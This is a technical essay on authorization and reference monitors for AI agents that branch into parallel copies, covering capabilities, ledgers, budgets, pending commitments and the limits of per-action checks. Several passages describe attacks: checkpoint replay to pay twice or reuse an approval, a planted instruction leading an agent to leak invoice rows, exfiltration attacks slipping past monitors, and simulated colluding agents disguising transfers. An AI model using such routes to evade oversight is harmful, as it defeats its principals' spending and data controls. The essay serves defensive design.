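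Revoking access to a resource has to revoke access through its other names too. Suppose a program opens files A and B, then sets a variable C to one of them, depending on a condition that the compiler can't evaluate. After the program closes A, the compiler also forbids writing through C, which might be A, but still allows writing to B. If the program closes C, the compiler forbids writing to any of the three. The compiler therefore rejects some programs that would have worked, but it never treats a closed file as open because of an alias. Each capability also belongs to one particular file, so a program can't satisfy a requirement to close A by closing B.

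A hotel's offer could work the same way. Asking about breakfast would leave the capability to accept the offer intact, while accepting would revoke it and return a capability to pay or cancel. Jia and colleagues tested the method on files, database locks, web pages and communication protocols, but did not prove that the complete system is sound.

### Copying the whole program

Type checkers examine a program's code, but a snapshot copies the program from outside. It saves the program's entire state, including the tokens in its memory. Many agent frameworks take snapshots, or checkpoints, so that an agent can resume after a crash, and a runtime can start several branches from the same one. If a runtime starts two branches from a snapshot of a Rust program that holds a single budget of €300, each branch has a budget of €300. Neither contains a line that copies a budget, and the compiler would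 accept both.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on an agent running Qwen3-32B, in which a malicious service crashes the agent just after it makes a payment. The framework restores the last checkpoint, from before the payment, and the agent pays again under a new reference number. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. The paper also describes an insider who deliberately rewinds an agent after it has obtained and used a manager's approval, a token good for one deletion. The insider then directs the agent to use the old approval for a different action.

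*Resume Means Resume* (2026), which tests five agent frameworks against a formal specification of how saving and resuming should work, calls that evidence a proof of concept, which seems fair for ten trials with one model. The objection to linear types applies regardless of how often agents misbehave, because any token made only of bits can be copied with the rest of the program. Its uniqueness has to come from something outside the snapshot.

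Hardware can prevent capabilities from being duplicated within one machine. CHERI keeps a hidden mark beside each capability in memory, and software can't turn unmarked data into a capability. A snapshot that saved memory as plain data would therefore contain the capability's bits but no working capability. CHERI still lets the scheduler, the software that decides which program runs next, duplicate a paused program with all its capabilities. Capstone prevents this by placing each paused program behind a linear capability, so only one instance can exist. This is too strict for intentional branching, because it prevents the branches as well as the duplicate tokens. The parent would have to copy the conversation and the plan as ordinary data and hand out tokens separately. A hotel on the other side of a network also can't see the hidden marks.

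When capabilities are used across more than one machine, somebody has to keep a record of their use. In AgentCap, anyone with the right public key can verify a token's signature without contacting the issuer. But the signature covers only fields that never change, such as the initial number of calls, so it is also valid on a copy of the token. Suresh and Gao have the gateway keep count of the remaining calls.

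A registry can make such a token behave linearly by recording its current holder. When the token moves, the registry changes the entry and the previous holder's copy stops working. This works only if the registry can tell the holders apart, which is difficult when they are exact duplicates. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, solve this problem by separating an agent's content from its identity. An external ledger gives each new or restored agent a new number, and the agent's rights belong to that number. An agent restored from a backup therefore has none of the earlier agent's rights, even if the two match byte for byte. When an agent forks, the ledger retires it and activates its successors in one step, and a right that allows a single holder goes to at most one of them.

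The ledger has to activate the successor and retire the predecessor in one step, because if it crashed after only activating the successor, both could act. Zhu and Wang tested 16 crash points and 32 orderings of competing requests and found no violations. They also prove that spent authority can't become valid again, assuming that every protected action goes through the system and that nobody can restore the ledger to an earlier state. An operator who restored the ledger from a backup would break the second assumption, and the ledger would accept spent tokens again. The prototype also accepts each caller's stated identity without checking it and leaves authentication to whoever deploys it.

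Keeping a record elsewhere makes a branch somewhat less independent. The token is now an entry in a ledger, and the bits that the branch carries only identify it. A branch that loses its connection to the ledger can't prove that its token is still good, and Zhu and Wang's system refuses the action in that case.

### Negotiating without the token

Suppose the ledger works perfectly and the traveller's €300 token goes to one of the three hotel branches. Only that branch can book. The other two can still ask about prices, since the right to enquire is harmless to copy. But a hotel might offer its best rate only to a customer who can accept on the spot, and those two branches can't accept without the token.

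The branches could pass the token around. But if each negotiation takes ten minutes and needs the token throughout, three of them take half an hour instead of ten minutes, and the parent gains little by branching. It would be faster to let all three negotiate provisionally and then give the token to the branch with the best offer, provided the offers stay open long enough. In the logic, the branches then remain a choice, because nothing is used up until someone picks one.

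Khan acknowledges a related limitation in his own system. His types reject some correct programs, including those in which independent agents legitimately share one budget and those that put off committing the money until a later task. For these cases he provides a shared pool, which relies on explicit coordination between the agents and on a lock inside the program. This gives up part of the types' appeal, because the compiler alone no longer rules out every mistake.

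### Using up the token on the day of the promise

A single agent can promise the same money twice, even with a token that nobody can copy. Suppose an assistant holds the only €300 token, and the system consumes the token when a payment goes through. On Monday the assistant books a €200 room, payable on Friday. On Tuesday it still has the whole token, so it books another room on the same terms. On Friday the token covers the first bill but only €100 of the second, so the traveller still owes €100.

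This example involved only one branch and no duplication. Linearity limits how often the holder can use a token, and here the promises didn't count as uses. If the system instead consumed €200 of the token on Monday, only €100 would be left on Tuesday, and the second booking would fail then, when a failure does the least harm. Zhu and Wang's ledger follows this rule by deducting an action's cost at the moment it authorizes the action, even if the action takes effect later.

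This rule leaves money idle. Before each call to a language model, Khan's system deducts the most the call could cost, then returns the difference afterwards. With his default estimation method, the deduction averaged 6.2 times the actual cost, although the median was 2.5 times. The estimate would be better for a hotel booking, which has a known price, but the money might be tied up for weeks.

Refunds bring back the problem of copying, because the program needs a receipt to claim the unused amount, and two branches that inherit the same receipt may both claim the refund. The ledger must therefore accept each receipt only once, as it does the original token. The refund must also be the right amount. When Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of what it charged, agents got back too much, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their limit.

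After the promise, the branch also holds an obligation, which the strict form of linearity would suit. A program with a linear obligation must pay, cancel or pass it on before finishing. The compiler can check that the code does this, but not that the code will run. If the parent stops a losing branch on Wednesday, the obligation disappears from memory, but €200 is still due to the hotel on Friday. The parent can pay or cancel only if the ledger recorded the booking on Monday, when it deducted the money.

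## Reference monitors that judge one action at a time

Recording Monday's booking in a ledger helps only if a reference monitor refuses later bookings that the remaining money can't cover. What a monitor can prevent depends on what it can do to a running program and how much of the agent's activity it can observe.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can intervene only by stopping it. Firewalls and most operating system protections are monitors of this kind. Such a monitor has access to the steps the program has taken and the one it is about to take, but not to what the program would do later or would have done in other circumstances.

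This places three requirements on the rule. First, each run must pass or fail by itself, because the monitor observes only one run. Second, if an unfinished run fails, every continuation of it must also fail, because the program might halt there, before any later step could repair the violation. Third, every failing run must fail after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to intervene at a particular step. A rule that meets all three requirements is a safety property. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and once it has happened, no later step can repair the violation.

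One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". If the program tries to send a message in the second state, the monitor stops it. A rule that total spending never exceeds €300 is also a safety property, although the monitor has to keep a running total. Basin (2012) also counts access rules that depend on a program's history as safety properties.

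A rule that a seller must provide any service a customer has paid for is not a safety property, because any unfinished run might still end with delivery, so a violation is never certain at any step. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but that doesn't deliver the service. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it because, as Schneider points out, it can't stop time from passing. For example, if an agent is told to cancel a hotel room by Thursday, a monitor could block every action a branch proposes and the deadline would still pass.

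### Holding back and inserting actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress an action while letting the program continue, and can insert an action that the program didn't propose.

Suppose a company requires its agent to log every payment, either before or after making it. A run with an unlogged payment doesn't yet break the rule, because the agent may still log it. A monitor that can only stop runs would have to enforce a stricter rule, such as logging each payment first. A monitor that can also delay or insert actions can hold the payment until the agent proposes the log entry and then release both, or it can write the entry itself.

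If a monitor could hold actions back indefinitely, it could enforce many rules that are not safety properties. This is difficult with agents because they usually need the result of one action to choose the next. For example, a branch can't negotiate with a hotel while the monitor is holding its first message. Holding effects back is more practical while a branch is only exploring and needs no outside response. A monitor is also limited in which actions it can insert. It can add a log entry, but it can't insert a cancellation that the hotel's terms don't allow.

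Most gateways for agents simply refuse an action, tell the agent and let it try something else. Schneider found that this approach doesn't add to the rules a monitor can enforce.

### How much history the monitor keeps

Consider again the traveller's limit of €300. Let *a* be the price of a proposed booking, *s* the amount that this branch has already committed, and *S* the amount that all branches together have committed. A monitor could apply any of these conditions:

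| Monitor | Condition | One branch books two €200 rooms | Two branches book one €200 room each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps no history | *a* ≤ 300 | Allows both | Allows both |
| Remembers its own branch | *s* + *a* ≤ 300 | Refuses the second | Allows both |
| Sees all branches | *S* + *a* ≤ 300 | Refuses the second | Refuses the second |

Only the last condition depends on the other branches. The other two are per-action checks, though one of them uses the branch's own history.

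David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove what a monitor with a history can guarantee. Their main example is an agent that looks for weaknesses in a client's website. It may contact only the client's addresses, may only retrieve pages, may send its reports only to the operator, and may make at most 10,000 requests. If the monitor has already admitted the events *e₁*, …, *eₙ*, it admits a new event *e* only if the event meets the other rules and

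cost(*e*) + cost(*e₁*) + … + cost(*eₙ*) ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the budget. Refused events don't enter the history. The proof that the admitted history always satisfies the contract is a short induction. An empty history satisfies it, and each step adds only an event that has passed the check. The argument makes no assumption about the language model, so it holds even if a malicious page has taken control of the agent. It does assume that every relevant effect passes through the monitor with a correct description.

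For a branching agent, the guarantee depends on whose events are in the history. David and colleagues label each event with the agent that caused it, so a single history can cover several agents. Suppose the website agent makes 1,000 requests and then splits into three branches. If the branches share one monitor, they have 9,000 requests left between them. If the runtime copies the monitor along with each branch, each copy starts its count at 1,000 and allows another 9,000. The total can reach 28,000, even though each copy correctly enforces the contract on its own history.

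### Session state in Bounded Agents

A history can also record what kinds of action an agent has taken. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps such a record for each session. A session covers the work on one task by an agent and any sub-agents it starts. The policy lists pairs of action types that may not both occur in a session. For example, an agent may read confidential documents or send email to outsiders, but not both. Longer ordered lists of action types catch indirect routes, such as reading a document, writing its contents to another file and then sending that file to a colleague.

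Muruaga proves that no sequence of admitted actions can bring about a prohibited outcome if every such outcome requires at least one listed pair of actions. The monitor has a record of whichever action in the pair came first, so it refuses the second. The monitor must admit actions one at a time to rule out races between sub-agents. The list must also be complete and stay fixed during the session.

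Muruaga tested the monitor on the 544 attacks in the InjecAgent collection that steal data by reading it and then sending it out. The monitor blocked all of them when its list was complete, but 39.9% got through when one pair was missing. The full system also checks approvals and whether an action fits the declared task. On AgentDojo, it reduced the share of legitimate user tasks that the agent completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve blocked actions.

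Muruaga also tried an attack that reads the data in one session and sends it in another, and the monitor allowed it. A runtime that opens a new session for each branch would create the same gap, because one branch could read a document, leave the text in a shared file and let another branch send it. Putting all branches in one session closes the gap but also blocks harmless emails. Once any branch has read a confidential document, no other branch can email an outsider, even to ask a hotel about parking.

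### The forbidden-workflow experiment

A more detailed history can reduce this problem by recording which data went into which file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A note from a supplier contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to use the email tool, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's origin shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

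The monitor records the actual tool calls and does not use the agent's account of them. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the recorded origins of everything the agent used to make it. Before an important action, the monitor compares the action's likely effect with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In the experiment, a gate blocked actions that were marked "violation" or "unknown".

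Hossain and colleagues wrote 36 pairs of cases, each with an attack and a matching harmless task. Recognising the attack required knowledge of earlier events in 24 pairs, while the proposed action was enough in the other 12. Of the 36 pairs, they used 12 for development and 24 for testing, with two small open models and five runs of each case. The runs with and without the gate were identical up to the first critical action, so the comparison isolates the gate's effect.

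| Outcome | Llama-3.1-8B, no gate | Llama-3.1-8B, gate | Qwen3-8B, no gate | Qwen3-8B, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack runs with an unauthorized effect | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

A separate test measured how much the monitor's memory contributed. On 80 scripted violations that depended on earlier events, the full monitor detected 69. It detected 48 without the links between files, and 16 without any cumulative state. The 80 cases are five variants of each of 16 attacks, so they provide less independent evidence than 80 unrelated cases would, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Even without cumulative state, the gate was better than no gate. With Llama, it allowed 31 unauthorized effects in 120 runs, compared with 52 when there was no gate.

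The monitor also depends on a complete record. When Hossain and colleagues hid part of the record, the monitor detected 51 of the 80 cases, down from 69. The share of harmless tasks completed also fell, to 76.7%, because the gate blocks unknowns.

People who approve actions one at a time have the same difficulty. In a study with 80 volunteers, those who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55% of unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact arguments, the user's instruction and a full log approved 32.5%. The rate was 24.2% with a display that connected the relevant events, but with 20 people per group, the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance.

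Every attack in this experiment took place within a single run, so a monitor that kept a record of its own branch had all the information it needed. Some rules, however, require information from more than one run.

### Conditions on a set of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general definition of such rules. It represents a system by the set *T* of all its possible runs. An ordinary property is a set *P* of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if every run is acceptable (*T* ⊆ *P*). A hyperproperty is a collection **H** of acceptable sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if *T* ∈ **H**. One example is a one-second limit on the average response time over all runs. Whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

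The traveller's limit has this form if each branch counts as a separate run. Let *t₁* be a run in which one branch books a €200 room, and *t₂* a run in which another branch books a different one. Let **H** contain every set of runs that costs at most €300 in total. Then

{*t₁*} ∈ **H**, {*t₂*} ∈ **H**, but {*t₁*, *t₂*} ∉ **H**.

No test on individual runs can express this rule. It would have to accept *t₁*, because that run is fine alone, and it would have to accept *t₂* for the same reason. It would then accept the two together. (A set contains each element only once, so the record of a run must include the branch's number. Otherwise two identical bookings would count as one.)

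Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k*-safety if every violation can be demonstrated with at most *k* runs. If every room costs at least €100, four runs are always enough to demonstrate a breach of the €300 limit. Without a minimum price, no fixed number of runs is enough, because many small payments can exceed the limit together while any smaller group of them stays within it. Comparing branches two at a time would therefore miss some overspending.

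Whether a monitor can enforce the €300 limit depends on what counts as one run. The designer can make the limit enforceable by having a single monitor record all the branches in one history. The total then passes €300 at the second booking, and the limit is an ordinary safety property of that history. This doesn't work for rules that compare what an agent did with what it would have done in a different situation, because the run in that other situation may never take place.

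### Local Allow, Global Deny

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies rules of this kind for AI agents. It uses the term "compositional authorization failure" for cases where every action passes its local check but the result violates a global policy. If the policy concerns single runs, one run is enough to show the failure, as with the invoices. If the policy concerns sets of runs, showing the failure takes a finite group of runs that together violate the policy, even though every action in them passes its check.

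Their global policy requires the agent to stay within the user's task, disclose only what its purpose justifies, respect the origin of data, stay within the user's consent, and use delegated authority only after a fresh check. The rule about purpose concerns pairs of runs, while the other four concern single runs, except for one form of the rule on data origins.

Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one situation, the user has an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the user has a confidential interview in that time instead, and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both situations, so either offer is acceptable on its own. But if the assistant chose the slot based on why the user is busy, the offer reveals something about that reason.

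For a run *t*, let low(*t*) be the ordinary inputs, including the declared purpose, and let hi(*t*) be the sensitive context. The function *D* extracts the part of that context that the purpose allows the agent to use, here the free and busy times. Let obs(*t*) be what the agent discloses, and let *α* extract the aspects of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as which slots it offers. The rule requires that for any two runs *t* and *t′* of the agent,

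if low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t′*)), then *α*(obs(*t*)) = *α*(obs(*t′*)).

If two situations differ only in information that the agent may not use, the agent must disclose the same thing in both.

The theorem needs a non-degeneracy condition to have any content. There must be two finite runs *a* and *b* that agree on the ordinary inputs and the authorized context but differ in what they disclose:

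low(*a*) = low(*b*), *D*(hi(*a*)) = *D*(hi(*b*)) and *α*(obs(*a*)) ≠ *α*(obs(*b*)).

This means the authorized information leaves the agent some choice. If no such runs exist, every system satisfies the rule. Pandey and colleagues also consider the case where the other four parts of the policy already remove the choice, for instance by forcing the assistant to offer the earliest free slot. In that case, checking each run on its own is enough for the whole policy.

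Their main theorem is that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of the purpose rule. The proof starts with a system whose only run is *t*, where *t* can be any run. In this system, the rule compares *t* only with itself, and a run always discloses the same thing as itself, so the system complies. An alarm on *t* would therefore be a false alarm. Since this is true of every run, the monitor can never raise an alarm. This holds even if the monitor remembers the entire run or uses a better language model.

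The proof is this short largely because of how a false alarm is defined. An offer of slot 11 counts as compliant when considered alone, even if the assistant making it is leaking information. A second theorem makes this definition more convincing. If one assistant picks a free slot at random and another picks according to the secret, both sometimes offer slot 11, and a monitor that sees only the offer can't tell which assistant made it. When agents behave randomly, comparing several runs provides statistical evidence but never certainty.

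Pandey and colleagues also showed such pairs to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model judged ten scenarios three times. When they saw one action at a time, eight models never blocked anything in the leaking pair. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 of 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 harmless trials. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 of 30 trials. The failures on single actions are unsurprising because the models lacked the information they needed. Llama's result is more informative because it shows that a monitor can miss the difference even when it sees both runs.

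### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to violations within a single run. In 22 of 60 runs of another test, an agent running Qwen3-30B shared more of a calendar than the user had agreed to, although each disclosure was acceptable alone. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that tracked the total disclosed left none and blocked no harmless runs.

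A monitor can also catch leaks if its operator accepts false alarms. For example, it could block every message the assistant sends after reading the reasons for busy slots, though this would block many harmless messages. It may be better to write the proposal using only the free and busy times, because an assistant that never sees the reasons can't reveal them. Branching makes this fairly easy, since the parent could give one branch a calendar without the reasons and let only that branch write to outsiders. The parent would also have to choose among the offers without using the reasons, or its choice could reveal them.

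The theorem also does not show that agents often leak in this way. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 runs of the scheduling task and found no leak, which puts the rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. An early analysis had reported a leak because the assistant's wording differed between the two situations, but the assistant had offered the same slots in both.

For branches that spend money, the same reasoning gives a weaker result. A monitor that sees only one branch can stop that branch from spending more than €300. But to avoid refusing any acceptable booking, it must let the branch spend the full €300, because the other branches might spend nothing. Three branches with such monitors can therefore spend €900 in total. The monitor could enforce a lower limit for each branch, but it would then refuse some bookings that the traveller could have afforded. Alternatively,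 it could take the other branches into account.

Taking them into account is much easier for spending than for leaks. Detecting the assistant's leak requires someone to stage a second run under different circumstances. The hotel branches all actually run, so their bookings can go into a shared record as they happen. The monitor then doesn't need statistics or hypothetical runs, as long as the record includes promised payments as well as completed ones.

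### Where per-action checks are enough

Monitors don't need a shared record when an act is forbidden regardless of what other branches do, such as paying a recipient the traveller hasn't named. As with attenuation, the number of branches makes no difference, because if each of the runs *t₁*, …, *tₙ* belongs to *P*, then {*t₁*, …, *tₙ*} ⊆ *P*. A separate monitor for each branch therefore works as well as a common one.

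Per-action checks perform well when a violation is visible in the action itself. In the study by Pandey and colleagues, all nine models blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider in every trial. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 38 of 40 such violations.

A history of action types can't replace these checks. The InjecAgent collection also contains 510 attacks that cause harm directly, and 60.4% of them got past Muruaga's monitor even when it had a complete list of forbidden pairs. Each attack that got past used a single permitted type of action with harmful details, such as the wrong recipient. The monitor doesn't examine those details, whereas Suresh and Gao's gateway does.

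Checks of either kind take little computing time. Muruaga's complete check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an idle laptop, and looking up the history took only a few thousandths of a millisecond. Hossain and colleagues' more detailed monitor added a median of 24 milliseconds, still short compared with a typical language model call. A check without shared state mainly reduces coordination. Schneider notes that computers in a distributed system can communicate less if each enforces its own rules. A branch with its own monitor doesn't have to wait for other branches' requests, and it can keep working if it loses contact with the ledger.

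A check without history is also more predictable, because it always gives the same result for the same proposal. Under a shared limit, a €200 booking may succeed or fail depending on whether another branch booked a minute earlier. Predictability makes the check easier to test thoroughly, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

A system can combine the two approaches because monitors used together enforce all of their rules. Schneider showed this for monitors that can only stop a run. Each branch's monitor could first reject unknown recipients and forbidden operations. Of the remaining proposals, only those that draw on something the branches share, such as the traveller's €300, would then have to go to the common record.

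## Commitments made by a branch and settled later

The company's bank statement eventually shows every branch's payments, but as a common record it is out of date whenever a branch has bought something and not yet paid for it.

Suppose a small company lets an agent spend $1,000 on office furniture. The runtime starts three branches to find a desk, some chairs and a cabinet. On day 0, each branch finds a dealer who asks $600, payable on day 5, and accepts. Before each acceptance, a monitor adds the price to what the company has already paid and compares the sum with the limit. The company has paid nothing yet, so the monitor calculates $0 + $600 three times and allows all three purchases, which leaves the company with $1,800 to pay on day 5.

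The monitor could step in again on day 5, allowing the first $600 payment and blocking the other two to keep spending within the limit. But the company would still owe $1,200 to two dealers who have met their obligations. To avoid that debt, the monitor would have had to refuse those two commitments on day 0.

Let *B* be the limit, *C* the amount already settled, *P* the most that pending commitments could still cost, and *a* the most that the new commitment could cost. The monitor above tests whether *C* + *a* ≤ *B*. It should test whether

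*C* + *P* + *a* ≤ *B*.

The sum *C* + *P* is the company's exposure. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines exposure in much the same way, as settled charges plus the maximum charge of every operation whose outcome is uncertain. The table shows both tests and the pending amounts under the second test.

| Acceptance | Settled | Pending | Test without pending commitments | Test with pending commitments |
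|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | $0 | $0 | $600, allowed | $600, allowed |
| Chairs | $0 | $600 | $600, allowed | $1,200, refused |
| Cabinet | $0 | $600 | $600, allowed | $1,200, refused |

The second and third branches can still accept offers totaling up to $400. When the company pays for the desk, $600 moves from *P* to *C* and the exposure stays the same.

### Why every check can pass

The failure follows from three premises:

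1. A commitment binds the principal before it settles.
2. The check reads only what has settled, or only what its own branch has done.
3. The branches commit before any of their commitments settles.

Therefore each check can pass while the total exceeds the limit, because for any limit there are amounts that fit within it individually but not together. The total may still stay within the limit if the branches happen to find cheap furniture.

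The second premise covers two checks, and only one of them needs the third premise. A check that reads only its own branch would allow all three purchases even if the dealers took the money immediately. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves this for any shared budget. Delay matters only for the better check, which reads everything the company has paid.

The first premise is false while something keeps the acceptance from reaching the dealer. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can defer an outgoing message, let the agent continue as if it had sent the message, and later release or refuse it. Three deferred acceptances don't bind anyone, so the parent could compare them and release one. The premise becomes true again when the monitor releases an acceptance, and the monitor must count the $600 at that point.

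Many existing checks fit the second premise. For instance, none of the inputs to Tran-Truong and colleagues' monitor change when another branch buys a desk. Giving the agents more information is a poor substitute for a better check. Heng ran teams of three agents that shared a budget of 20 command runs. The teams exceeded the budget in all five trials, and in four of another five when they could see the live count. When the software around the models kept the count and refused the twenty-first command, every trial stopped at 20. Five trials per condition is a small sample, but the last result is guaranteed if the software works.

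Those commands took effect immediately, whereas *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulation to test the effect of delay. Fifty purchasing agents share a tolerance for losses of $250,000, and a price alert prompts them all to buy during the same 50 time steps. With only individual limits, losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker that stopped all purchases once a shared record of settled losses reached the tolerance. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when they were recorded immediately, but at 2.2 times when they took 50 steps to appear. The shared record therefore helped little when the delay was as long as the burst of buying.

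The third premise concerns timing. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) describes a case with almost no delay, in which a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits, two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, both checks read 9, and the total reaches 11. This takes some bad luck, because the second check must fall in the short interval between the first check and its transfer. When furniture is bought on credit, the interval is five days, so the checks of agents that can buy within minutes will nearly always fall inside it. The company could make each branch wait for the previous purchase to settle, but then running several branches would have little advantage over running one.

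### A monitor with a shared record of exposure

Someone who builds reference monitors may object that the second premise describes a bad one. A good reference monitor would keep a single record of exposure for all branches and check and update it in one indivisible step, so it would refuse the chairs.

This objection is correct, so the argument is only a reason to distrust checks limited to one branch or to completed payments, not a reason to abandon monitors. The theorem of Pandey and colleagues about leaks is no obstacle to monitors either, because a monitor can record every purchase.

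Without the indivisible step, two branches could still race each other, as in Peng's example. A global lock would prevent this by making each action wait until the previous one has been checked and carried out. Peng considers this correct but too broad, since unrelated actions would wait too. Peng instead proposes a system that protects only the facts a rule depends on, either by reserving them when it makes the decision or by checking them again before the action takes effect.

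*Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) specifies such a monitor for payments. In one step, it checks current authority and remaining capacity, books the payment and records the outcome. In the paper's tests, two 40-unit payments draw on a shared cap of either 70, which covers only one of them, or 100, which covers both. The researchers ran 624 orderings of checks, commitments and disruptive events, such as a withdrawal of authority. The full design matched an independently coded reference in all of them, while a version that reused earlier capacity results differed in 188. The researchers wrote both the cases and the reference, so the result supports the logic of the rule but does not show how a real bank's systems would perform.

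Even the full design ended above the cap in 56 orderings, because the cap fell after the monitor had correctly admitted a payment. For example, if the furniture company cuts its limit to $500 on day 2, it still owes $600 for the desk. A check on day 0 could have prevented this only by refusing a permitted purchase.

### Promises that are hard to record

A shared record includes only the commitments that someone recognises. For example, a branch may have an email tool for asking questions and a purchase tool that the monitor guards. If the branch writes "we'll take the desk" in an email, the company may owe $600 even though the branch never called the purchase tool.

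Heng proves that a monitor that stores only a summary of the situation can safely allow an action only if the action is valid in every situation that fits the summary. For example, if the summary records that some command runs are left but not how many, the monitor can safely allow only one more. A monitor that records "sent an email to a dealer" cannot distinguish a question from an acceptance. It could count every such email as a purchase, but two emails about $600 desks would then use up the budget. It could instead use a language model to read the emails, but then the record would depend on the model's judgment. Mohammadi's design charges any action it can't identify at the rate of the most expensive class that fits. But when colluding agents in the simulation passed off final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs.

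The maximum cost may also be uncertain. The desk has a fixed price, but a removal firm's hourly bill has no maximum unless the contract sets one. In Mohammadi's simulation, recording half the proper charge led to excessive losses in 32% of runs. Recording four times the proper charge was safe but allowed only 5% of the proposed value to go through. An underestimate may go unnoticed until the bill arrives, whereas an overestimate causes refusals that somebody will notice.

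Some promises conflict without costing anything. If two branches sell the company's old desk to different buyers, the company can keep only one promise. Peng includes exclusive claims of this kind among the facts that a monitor can maintain, and the record can treat the desk as a budget of one. A budget doesn't work when the conflict lies in a combination of different promises. Suppose one branch promises that customers X and Y will receive their deliveries on the same day, another promises the same to Y and Z, and a third promises X and Z different days. The company can keep any two of these promises but not all three. Heng proves that checking groups of a fixed size isn't enough in general, because for every *k* there are sets of constraints in which any *k* are compatible but the whole set is not. The monitor would have to test each new promise against all the others together, and there's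 no running total to make that quick.

### When exposure begins

Many business messages fall between an enquiry, which costs nothing, and an order, which costs the full price. A workable rule is to count a cost as soon as it can arise without a further decision by the company. The table applies this rule to purchases, though the contract's terms and governing law can change the answer.

| Commitment | Exposure begins | Amount |
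|---|---|---|
| Revocable offer by the company | When the branch sends it | Full price, until the offer expires or the dealer confirms its withdrawal |
| Option that the company buys | When the branch buys it | The fee; the price is added when the company exercises the option |
| Acceptance subject to the company's own approval | When the company approves | Full price |
| Acceptance subject to an outside event | When the branch accepts | The most that could fall due |
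| Binding acceptance | When the branch accepts | Full price |

A revocable offer is the least obvious case, because the company owes nothing until the dealer accepts and may withdraw the offer before then. But the dealer can accept before a withdrawal arrives. If three branches each send a $600 offer and the monitor counts none of them, three dealers can accept within the same minute, and the company then owes $1,800. An offer from a dealer to the company is different, because the company owes nothing unless a branch accepts it.

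Options are useful when several branches are looking for the same thing. Suppose three branches each pay $20 for the right to buy a desk at $600 within a week. The exposure is $60, and all three prices are guaranteed for the week. When the parent exercises the best option, the exposure rises to $660. If another branch tried to exercise a second option, the monitor would refuse because the exposure would reach $1,260. The fees pay for a choice among the three desks, like the choice that linear logic writes as &.

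The most that could fall due under several conditional acceptances may be less than the sum of their prices. Suppose the company is planning a summer party, again with $1,000. One branch hires a marquee for $600 on condition that the forecast on day 3 is for rain. Another hires outdoor tables for $600 on condition that it is dry. The company will owe $600 whatever the weather, yet a monitor that adds the two prices would refuse the second booking. If *Lᵢ*(*w*) is what commitment *i* costs in scenario *w*, the exposure is

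*C* + max over *w* of Σ *Lᵢ*(*w*),

which here is $0 + $600.

Kurz and colleagues use scenarios in a similar way when a bank wants to be sure that it can cover losses from its payments. Each source of cover *j* has a capacity *Cⱼ*(*w*) and may be valid only for certain losses. The bank admits a payment only if, in every scenario *w*, there are amounts *xᵢⱼ*(*w*) ≥ 0 such that

Σⱼ *xᵢⱼ*(*w*) ≥ *Lᵢ*(*w*) for every loss *i*, and Σᵢ *xᵢⱼ*(*w*) ≤ *Cⱼ*(*w*) for every source *j*,

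with *xᵢⱼ*(*w*) = 0 wherever source *j* can't cover loss *i*. Comparing total losses with total cover is not enough. If a new payment could lose 4 units and the only cover valid for it is 2 units, 6 spare units reserved for other losses don't help. Of 576 configurations that the researchers tried, the comparison of totals wrongly admitted 69.

The bank can allocate different amounts of cover in different scenarios only if it learns which scenario it is in before the allocation is due. Kurz and colleagues give the example of a source that can cover either of two beneficiaries but must name one before anyone knows which will suffer the loss. The bank could cope with either scenario if it knew which one was coming, but naming either beneficiary in advance fails in one of the two scenarios. They therefore require that if the bank can't yet distinguish scenarios *w* and *w′* when an allocation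 is due, the allocation must be the same in both, so *xᵢⱼ*(*w*) = *xᵢⱼ*(*w′*).

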